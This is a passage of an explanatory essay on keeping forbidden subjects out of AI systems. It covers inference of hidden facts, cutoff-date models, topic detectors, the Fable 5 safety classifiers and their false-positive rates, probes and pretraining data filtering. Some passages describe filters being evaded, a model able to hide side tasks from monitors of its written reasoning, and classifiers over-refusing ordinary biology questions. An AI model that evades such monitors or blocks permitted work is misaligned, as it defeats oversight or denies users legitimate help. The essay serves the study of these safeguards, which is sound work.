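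Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, took a different approach. It does not sort questions into safe and dangerous ones. It limits how much all the answers together can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

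P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With a small ε, any output is nearly as likely with Ana's record as without it, so seeing the output can change the odds of any guess about her by a factor of at most e^ε. The values of ε add up across answers. Ten answers that each satisfy the condition with ε = 0.1 together satisfy it with ε = 1, so a designer can set a limit on the total and stop answering when it is reached.

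The 70% signals fit this scheme. A survey in which each person gives a true answer with probability 0.7 and a false one otherwise has e^ε = 0.7/0.3, or ε of about 0.85. If the surveyor asks one person five times, with fresh randomness each time, the majority vote is correct 84% of the time, and the total ε is five times as large. To keep the majority vote at 70%, a designer has to make each of the five answers noisier.

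The tracker shows that a restriction on an AI can fail even if every permitted question is harmless. Dinur and Nissim's theorem implies that giving an AI only vague answers about a subject protects little if it can collect enough of them. It would be better to limit the total information about H that the system receives across all topics. This is realistic for a fact about one person, because a developer can train a model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single document.

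Differential privacy does not extend well to whole subjects. It hides what depends on one record but lets general patterns through, so that a hospital can still learn that smoking causes cancer. Human psychology is one such pattern, and it shows up in nearly everything people write. If 1,000 documents bear on a fact and each has an ε of 0.1, their combined limit is 100, which is effectively no protection. The guarantee also covers only what passes through the noisy procedure, so an AI with a camera or a web browser can gather its own evidence. For something as broad as psychology, nobody knows how to calculate how much a training corpus reveals.

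### Models that infer what nobody told them

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can make this kind of inference during training. The researchers had in mind a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact but leaves hints to it scattered across many documents. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction between known cities and five unknown places with labels such as "City 50337", using about 5,000 statements for each place. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown place, so none gave away the answer by itself, and the researchers added noise to the distances.

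City 50337 was Paris. The researchers asked the trained model which country the city was in or what people eat there, without showing it any of the distances again or letting it reason in writing. It did consistently better than the baseline, which suggests that it had identified the city while learning to predict distances. In other tests, models that had seen only single coin flips could state how biased a coin was. Some that had seen only inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write down its definition and compute its inverse.

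Putting up to 200 of the training statements into the model's prompt worked much worse than training the model on them. This matters for oversight because no one could read how the trained model reached its conclusion. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the two were compared, but the inference was unreliable and the models failed to learn some functions at all.

The Paris result is weaker evidence about restrictions than it seems, because ordinary training had already taught the model where Paris is and what Parisians eat. The model had to connect a new label to a city it knew well, using thousands of statements that all pointed to the answer. An AI that had never read anything about cities would have found this much harder. The result is more worrying for a restriction that hides one link between familiar things, such as which programmer reviews the plans.

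Later work extended this to a model's knowledge of itself, a subject that some proposals would forbid. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later. It also describes a finding by Betley and colleagues that a model can infer and state the behaviour its developers are training it to show. Even if developers kept every document about an AI's design out of its training data, the AI might still learn something about that design from being trained.

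Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tested whether models could find facts that were absent from their training data because scientists had not yet published them. They trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and DNA sequence changes that produce a given pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The models made some discoveries, and made more when the training set contained more monofacts, which are facts that appear in it exactly once.

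The explanation comes from a statistical rule that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a large share of a sample consists of things seen only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. A model that has learned the data well will put a similar share of its guesses on things it has never seen, and some of those guesses are true. Leaving out errors that shrink with more data and better calibration, the expected share D of a model's output that consists of true new facts satisfies

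α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ.

Here μ is the share of monofacts, α and β are the lowest and highest probability that a plausible unseen candidate is true, and ρ is the fraction of the model's unseen guesses that are implausible. With the invented values μ = 0.2, α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 3% and 10% of the output would be discoveries. When a plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, the model also makes one false claim for every discovery.

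A restricted model that infers forbidden facts will therefore also produce falsehoods, and it may not know which are which. This gives some protection if nobody can check the answers, but much less if a laboratory can easily test them. The theory also suggests that careless deletion might backfire. A filter that removes most copies of each fact but leaves a single copy of many of them would produce a training set full of monofacts. The theory assumes that documents arrive at random, which is not true of filtered data, so this prediction would need testing.

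These models had also trained on materials science and genomics, so the experiments show that models can infer facts beyond those already known in a subject they have studied, which is easier than recovering a missing subject. But Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the benefit of monofacts can carry over from one scientific field to another if the model also gets some data from the second field. This resembles the forum commenter's point about general thinking skill. It also gives developers a reason to remove a subject completely, since any remaining data may let the model apply skills learned elsewhere.

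### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Most forbidden subjects have unclear boundaries, but a date is easy to define. Several groups have recently trained language models only on text written before a cut-off date, which makes everything after that date a forbidden subject. Their results show how well such a boundary holds.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text published before 1931, then measured the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probability was lower for events after the cut-off, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) ran a similar test with 2,344 events and found the same pattern in models with several cut-offs. Llama 3.1, a modern model, assigned about the same probability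 to events from every period.

These models did not work out the twentieth century from the nineteenth, as we would expect from the mutual information condition. The newspapers of 1913 contain little information about who would be president in 1961, because too many chance events came in between, and no reasoning can recover the missing information. Entanglement varies greatly between subjects, and exclusion is most promising where the forbidden facts depend on chance.

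Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove modern documents, but the 1930 model can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or through documents with the wrong date. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes, and mention an earlier model of Victorian London that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". They also considered the usual way of turning a raw model into an assistant unsafe for their purpose, because the example conversations come from modern people or modern models. They thought deleting modern facts from those conversations would not be enough, because modern patterns of language would remain, so they built their answers almost entirely from words in the old documents.

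*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites research which found that telling a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model might avoid naming a war but still forecast grain prices that make sense only if the war is coming.

The more important test is whether a model can make later discoveries in science, where the evidence available before the cut-off may largely determine what can be found. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether their model can come up with inventions such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model limited to what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

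In their first experiment, Levine and colleagues took a model whose training text ended in 1930, showed it a few programs in Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years later, and asked it to write others. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. When they gave it a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. They think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Models trained on the modern web did far better, but the models trained on old text improved slowly and steadily with size. This is a small example of general skill carrying over to a subject that the training data could not have covered.

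*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one version of a model trained on text from before 1900. Its developer used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that the physics of its time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model has to work out why its theories fail. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But if whoever designs the rewards knows modern physics, each reward gives the model another hint about the answer, so its success is weaker evidence of what it could infer from old books alone.

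A model that seems to infer something may simply remember it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) considers tests on discoveries made after a model's cut-off stronger than tests on known ones, but warns that indirect contamination is still possible. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which an open model with 20 billion parameters was shown pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, and asked which was the reinterpretation of the evidence. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, about chance, when every name was replaced. Even then, it got the relativity case right every time. The model was small by current standards and each condition had only 60 trials, so the experiment is better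 evidence about how to test inference than about what the strongest models can do.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is a deeper limit. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that language models can derive the consequences of given assumptions and choose the most plausible of several known explanations. He thinks one could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but that it could not invent them. Newton's physics fitted almost all the data at the time, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had few errors to prompt a new theory.

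If Zahavy is right, a forbidden subject is harder to infer when it needs a new basic concept, but few restrictions would benefit from this. Working out that a basement contains a pump, or that Ana skims plans on Friday evenings, requires choosing among familiar explanations, which he agrees models can do. Mathematical subjects are even easier to infer, since everything in them follows from axioms that the AI is allowed to know. While Uzunoglu and colleagues were writing their paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and to a construction in which the equations for fluid flow break down after a finite time.

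### How much exclusion is enough

Yudkowsky replies to his own examples that an exclusion need only be good enough for its purpose. By that standard, excluding the basement is manageable. The builders could make the AI forecast the electricity bill from last year's average and accept that the forecast will be wrong when it rains, which would do little harm for most purposes. Damaging a mathematician's arithmetic around 333 would do more harm, because the error could spread into any calculation that uses the number.

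How much the AI can safely infer about a person depends on the harm the restriction is meant to prevent. If the worry is that a detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, the AI can know many facts about Ana as long as it never combines them into a detailed simulation. If the worry is that the AI will manipulate her, guesses that are right 70% of the time may already be too accurate, since it can try again on the next plan.

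An imperfect exclusion can still protect well against harms that require many correct answers at once, but the protection is much weaker if the AI can run experiments. Suppose a dangerous procedure has 20 steps, and the AI has to infer each of them independently. If it has a 97% chance of getting each step right, it has about a 54% chance of getting the whole procedure right. If its chance on each step is 70%, its chance of getting all 20 right is below one in a thousand. But if it can test every step and make up to three independent guesses at each, its chance on each step rises from 70% to 97.3%, and its chance of completing the procedure rises to about 58%.

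## Defining a forbidden topic and recognising when it comes up

Even an exclusion that only has to be good enough needs a component that detects when the forbidden subject comes up. That component has to contain a description of the subject, and the more complete the description, the more it resembles the knowledge that the builders wanted to keep out. For example, a detector that catches every attempt to model Ana, the programmer who reviews the laboratory's chemistry plans, has to contain a good deal of information about her. The pointer problem is that builders must first describe a forbidden subject, in every form it may take, to a system that is not supposed to consider it.

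Builders can put the description of the forbidden topic in a separate program, so that the AI itself never holds it. That program still has to recognise the topic in all its forms. A rule that makes a mathematician ignore the digits 333 misses 101001101, which is 333 in binary, and 29 November, which is the 333rd day of an ordinary year. To cover every form, the program would have to calculate whether any given expression equals 333, and would therefore do the arithmetic that the builders wanted to prevent.

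Human psychology has no exact definition, unlike the number 333, so builders have to describe it in words, by examples, or by the harm they fear. A description in words leaves out whatever nobody thought to name, such as the planner's running score of features that successful plans share, which models Ana without mentioning her. Examples cover more cases, because a classifier trained on them also reacts to similar ones, but its builders cannot be sure what it will treat as similar.

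Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside its text. A company may hire someone to break into its own network and report the weak points. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, this differs from a crime in who does the work and with what authorisation. The wording of a question may reveal neither. An even more awkward boundary appears in Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026, which aim to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. A request can therefore become permissible because a competitor has released a better model.

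### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A list of forbidden topics lets through anything nobody thought of, while a list of permitted topics blocks it. Builders soon discover gaps in a permitted list because useful work stops, but gaps in a forbidden list can go unnoticed until the system uses one. This is a strong reason to prefer a permitted list for a system whose mistakes could be catastrophic, although somebody then has to keep approving new topics.

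In Arbital's design without self-modification, human monitors recognise when a forbidden topic comes up. The AI that Yudkowsky worried about, which tries to open a new topic every second, would send them 86,400 requests a day. At five minutes per request, reviewing them would take 7,200 hours a day, or 900 people working eight-hour shifts. If the monitors misjudged 1% of the requests, they would make 864 mistakes a day.

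The monitors could save time by approving broader topics. One approval for "metallurgy" replaces thousands of smaller ones, but the AI might then take metallurgy to include the question of which metallurgical plans Ana will accept. A permitted list still has the pointer problem, since somebody has to describe what each entry covers. However, an overly narrow description makes the AI less useful if the topic is permitted, and less safe if the topic is forbidden.

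Some subjects are easier to exclude than others. Yudkowsky noted that excluding distant civilisations might do little damage to the rest of an AI's knowledge, because nobody has seen any aliens and no everyday fact depends on them. People are much harder to exclude. He suggested that the AI might need an exception for its programmers, with a finer model of some of their intentions but not one good enough to manipulate them. He did not explain how to draw that line, and Garrabrant later doubted that overseers could ever distinguish legitimate modelling of people from manipulative modelling.

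### A test that may err in only one direction

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson predicate* (2015) turns the logic of a permitted list into a precise requirement. It describes a test that labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may fail to clear any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. Builders therefore need only some condition that guarantees the absence of consciousness, not a complete theory of it.

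The same kind of test could be used for other subjects. A detector for Ana could return "definitely not about Ana" or "don't know", and the laboratory would run only the programs it clears. An older entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, explains that a program needs clearance from only one trusted test. Researchers could therefore write separate tests for separate families of programs, and each test would increase the number of programs cleared. The errors also add up. If each of ten tests wrongly clears one program in a million, together they may wrongly clear as many as ten in a million.

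In Arbital's self-modifying design, such a test must cover every change the AI might make to itself and every subprogram it might run, and the pieces that pass must be enough to build the entire AI. It is hard to meet this requirement while also closing loopholes, because the simplest way to close them is to let fewer pieces pass.

Bogdan Butnaru, a forum commenter, added that the test must not itself do what it is meant to prevent. Running a program to see whether it behaves like a person may create the person. Likewise, a laboratory could check whether a program models Ana by comparing the program's predictions with her reviews, but it would have to generate predictions of Ana to do so.

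Another commenter, in a discussion of Yudkowsky's original essay *Nonperson Predicates*, thought that complete safety would mean rejecting everything nobody can analyse, which is nearly everything. The commenter suggested copying spam filters instead. A spam filter measures how often certain features occur in known spam and in known ordinary mail, then estimates the probability that a new message is spam. This approach gives up the guarantee of safety, since spam filters let some spam through and block some ordinary mail. It also needs labelled examples to learn from, and nobody has a collection of programs known to be conscious.

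### What Rice's theorem rules out

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Some properties of a program depend only on what it outputs for each input, not on how it is written. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No test can always tell correctly whether a program predicts Ana's reviews. Suppose such a test, T, existed. For any program P, we could build a program Q that runs P, ignores the result, and then predicts Ana's next review. Q would predict her reviews if P finishes, but would never reach the prediction if P runs forever. Applying T to Q would therefore show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so T cannot exist.

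Rice's theorem concerns a program's outputs, whereas an epistemic exclusion also limits its intermediate computations. The same construction applies to these. If Q calculates Ana's next review and then discards it, a perfect test for that hidden calculation would solve Turing's halting problem. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes something about a given topic.

The theorem rules out only a test that is always right and always gives a definite answer. A restriction could still use a test that rejects everything it cannot clear, as the nonperson predicate does. Programmers rely on such tests every day. Many compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run, reject any program that tries to divide a word by a number, even if the faulty line would never run. They reject some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite until they pass.

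The proof also depends on programs that may run forever, but a builder can give every program a time limit. A checker can then run each program to its limit and record what it does. That would be enough for some subjects, but Butnaru's objection applies to mindcrime. Builders can also avoid arbitrary programs and assemble the AI from parts they have already cleared.

Rice's theorem does not show how much useful computation a cautious test would reject, which is the question that matters in practice. The theorem also assumes an exact definition of the property being tested. Nobody has given one for human psychology, so the pointer problem arises before the theorem applies.

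### When the filter has less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter, like those on public language models, that checks prompts before they reach the model and uses less computation than the model does. Developers want such filters because one as large as the model would roughly double the computation needed for each answer.

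Ball and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, some language models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that uses less computation than the model. Someone can write harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones, although the model can extract their harmful meaning. Ball and colleagues also described a setting in which filtering a model's outputs is computationally intractable. They concluded that a filter outside the model cannot ensure safety, and that a system's judgement about what to do cannot be separated from its intelligence.

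Like Rice's theorem, the result has limits. It shows only that such models exist, and it concerns prompts designed to get through. A filter can still block the whole family of prompts it cannot tell apart, if the developer accepts losing the harmless ones. The proof also depends on the model having more computing power than the filter, so it does not cover a filter with as much.

A forbidden-topic detector that can initially keep up with a self-improving AI will fall behind if the AI becomes more capable and the detector stays the same. If both improve, somebody has to check that the improved detector still recognises the same topic.

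### The filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 is one of the best-documented attempts to recognise forbidden subjects in practice. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also check for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

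The biology classifier starts from written rules about what content it should allow or block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls these rules a constitution. For the August 2026 version, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally reacted to harmful content and to dual-use research.

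For cybersecurity, the published rules divide requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include testing a client's network by breaking into it. Fable 5 blocks these until Anthropic can better identify who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as identifying publicly accessible systems, mostly serve defence. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction.
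- Benign uses include secure coding, debugging and reading system logs.

These rules don't cover some related subjects, such as fraud without malicious software, though separate classifiers block some of them. A rule can also change what counts as forbidden. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, says that the model may search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that users normally receive. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, which attackers often lack.

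A boundary drawn by training is never exact, so Anthropic adds a safety margin. A classifier can be thought of as scoring each request and blocking those above a threshold. Widening the margin means lowering the threshold, which blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. In an invented example, a threshold of 0.5 blocks 90% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones, while a threshold of 0.2 blocks 99% and 8%. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. For ambiguous requests, the classifier therefore behaves like a permitted list.

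Whether users can see a filter also affects how broad it has to be. Anthropic at first hid one safeguard, against helping with AI development, from users. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore has to be more robust and will flag more harmless requests. It then made the safeguard visible and accepted the extra false positives.

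In Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity check runs in two stages. A probe, a small classifier that works on the numbers inside the model, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A language model's output and the probe's verdict then together determine whether the conversation is blocked. To train the language model, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added attacks generated by automated testers, and gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks.

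When the classifiers block a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. At launch the fallback model was always Claude Opus 4.8. Since August, blocked biology requests have gone to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The fallback limits what the filter can achieve, because users can always get whatever the weaker model can provide. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the classifiers fired consistently on cybersecurity tasks, so the public model performed nearly the same on them as Opus 4.8.

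### How often the filter is wrong

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both justified and unjustified fallbacks, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average, so a biology student might have met fallbacks constantly while a programmer never met one.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June, shows how uneven the filter was. Its pseudonymous developer gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 multiple-choice questions from a public exam collection, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 in virology. They blocked 9 in college chemistry, 8 in college medicine, and none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics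 or computer security.

The rates are rough because the developer used only the first 15 questions in each subject, not a random sample. Even so, the result for school biology is too lopsided to be chance, and it fits Anthropic's account that it deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch. The classifier recognised biology fairly well, but Anthropic feared only a small part of it. The day after the launch, a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" and got the fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Within days the question received a normal answer.

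The August rewrite of the biology rules cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic still sends professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reported a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives for Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the change as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, which is a different measure.

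Not all of this improvement came from better recognition. ITPro quotes Anthropic's explanation that the figure fell partly because the model is now allowed to look for software flaws. Allowing requests that were previously blocked reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling requests apart. Anyone comparing two versions of a filter has to know whether the rules changed between them.

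Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, so multiplying the two biology figures suggests that roughly 9% of the fallbacks at launch remain (0.15 × 0.60). The same calculation for cybersecurity gives about 16% (0.40 × 0.40), but this is less reliable because the two figures may count different things. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the cybersecurity safeguards now resemble those of Opus 5.5, a less capable model, so part of the fall may again come from a changed boundary.

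These figures measure how often the filter interrupts people, not how often it misses something. On Anthropic's own collection of harmful cybersecurity examples, the classifiers for Fable 5.1 scored at the top of the scale. But such a collection contains only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include, and misses in actual use are hard to count because nobody flags them. People can also evade filters, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding.

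### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 99 dangerous sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged sessions are dangerous.

The general formula, where p is the share of sessions that are dangerous, c the share of those that the filter catches, and w the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags, is

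P(dangerous | flagged) = c·p / (c·p + w·(1 − p)).

When dangerous sessions are very rare, the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the rate of wrongful flags than on the catch rate. Raising the catch rate to 100% would catch one more dangerous session and leave the share at about 1%. Cutting wrongful flags from 1% to 0.1% of harmless sessions would raise it to about 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 10,000.

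Filters use two stages partly because the second can remove most of the first's false alarms. Suppose a second classifier examines only the 10,098 sessions that the first one flagged, and flags 98% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It blocks 97 dangerous sessions and 500 harmless ones, so about 16% of the blocked sessions are dangerous. Compared with blocking everything the first classifier flagged, this misses two more dangerous sessions but spares about 9,500 harmless ones. It also saves money, because the larger classifier runs on only about 1% of the traffic. These figures assume that the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both react to the word "virus", the second adds little.

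A mild response to an alarm is also better because most alarms are false. If the laboratory accused everyone whose session its filter flagged, it would be wrong about 99 times in 100. With a fallback, a harmless user only gets a somewhat weaker answer. Reviewing all 10,098 flagged sessions at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, most of it spent on harmless users such as students and nurses.

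### Recognising a thought instead of a question

The classifiers on Fable 5 have an easier task than the detector in the behaviorist genie. They screen users' questions, which are written in human language and have a beginning and an end, and people can read and label thousands of them. The genie's detector has to recognise an internal computation, such as an unnamed quantity that becomes active when it rains and functions as a model of the basement pump. To collect labelled examples of an AI modelling Ana, the laboratory would already need to be able to tell when an AI is modelling her.

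False alarms also do more damage in a long chain of reasoning. If an AI plans an experiment in 200 harmless steps and a detector wrongly stops 1% of such steps, the chance of finishing the plan without interruption is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Agents already face a similar problem. The developer of the June test warned that one blocked question can halt a larger job that depends on it. A builder could let the AI retry with a cruder model at each stop, as the Arbital design proposes, but errors from the cruder models would build up in the plan.

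Probes on internal activations offer a partial way in. Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes a text. A simple linear probe takes the activations h at one layer and calculates

score = w·h + b,

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for texts about the subject and low for others. The labels belong to the texts, which people can read, so nobody has to label the computations themselves. The model has already computed h in order to answer, so the extra cost is small, and Anthropic can afford to run a probe on all of Fable 5.1's traffic.

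A probe might also recognise a subject that the filters in Ball and colleagues' proof would miss. Those filters fail because they have too little compute to extract a prompt's meaning, whereas a probe reads what the model has already extracted with its greater compute. The proof concerns filters that work outside the model's internals. These points give a reason to try probes, but they don't prove that probes work.

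The main weakness of probes is that they learn from subjects people can already label. A probe trained on texts about programmers may react to Ana's name and still miss the running score of successful plans. It may also react to a safety notice that mentions staff, even though the network is not modelling them. At best, it detects that a subject is present in the network's processing, not what the network is doing with it. A probe also fits only one set of weights, so its builders must retest it whenever the weights change.

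Many current models write out their reasoning in human language before they answer, so a classifier built to check questions can check that reasoning too. But the written reasoning may not include everything the model computes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

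Even a perfect probe of the kind used on Fable 5.1 would not be an epistemic exclusion, because the model has already begun to analyse the request by the time there are activations to score. Blocking the response keeps the result from the user but leaves the knowledge in the weights, where vetted users of Mythos 5.1 can still draw on it.

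## Removing the knowledge, or blocking its use

A classifier that screens questions leaves the model's knowledge intact. Developers can go further by keeping a forbidden subject out of the model, or by letting the model learn it and then interfering with its processing so that the knowledge goes unused. In tests of both approaches on language models so far, teaching a model a subject it never learned has been much harder than recovering knowledge that developers suppressed afterwards. But a model that never learned a subject can still use facts about it that appear in its prompt.

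### Keeping a subject out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast collection of text. Developers can remove documents about a forbidden subject from that collection before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and compared those trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text.

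Their filter has two stages to save computation. In the first, a large language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched the training text for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to raise concern and went into the training set. The rest went to a classifier that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier takes context into account, so a history of vaccination could pass even if it mentioned several pathogens. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged.

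O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about harmless facts related to dangerous ones. Such tests can overstate knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format that scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance in it. Outside biology, the researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

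The models were small and weak, since the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got half of the standard biology questions right. Filtering might harm a more capable model in ways these tests would not reveal.

Developers of biological models already rely on this kind of filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leave out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Nobody had measured how well either exclusion would withstand further training.

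### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on whatever text they like, and safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the forbidden biology for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The models were still resistant at the end, and had resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

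One of those older safeguards is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model until forbidden text no longer produces the internal activity it used to. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, not chosen for biology, quickly undid it and had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, so a little more training can remove it.

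Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered the questions well, because filtering had removed facts about one subject but not the ability to read and reason. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, and models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one. But no model resisted fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract attached.

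O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing facts with false ones. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and added these to the training data. This did not reliably help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that biology-style text taught the models to exploit patterns in the questions.

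Filtering seems to suit precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It works less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive language, which a model can pick up without specialised knowledge. This is a problem for the proposal to build AI without human models. The strict filter for one area of biology removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, but a filter for human psychology would have to remove novels, news, letters and most of the web.

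### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph of an article on farming concerns vaccines. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in the English pages OpenAI trained it on. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

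Two ways of filtering medical tokens were tested. In one, the model could read a token as context but learned nothing from predicting it. In the other, a blank marker replaced the token, so the model never saw it. Replacing the tokens was more effective.

To express how much medicine a model had missed, Rathi and Radford compared it with unfiltered models. Suppose a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation C, makes prediction errors of average size L on medical text. If an unfiltered model needs only C₀(L) to reach the same error, then

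slowdown = C / C₀(L).

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token replacement. The model trained with token replacement predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model given one seven-thousandth of the training. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

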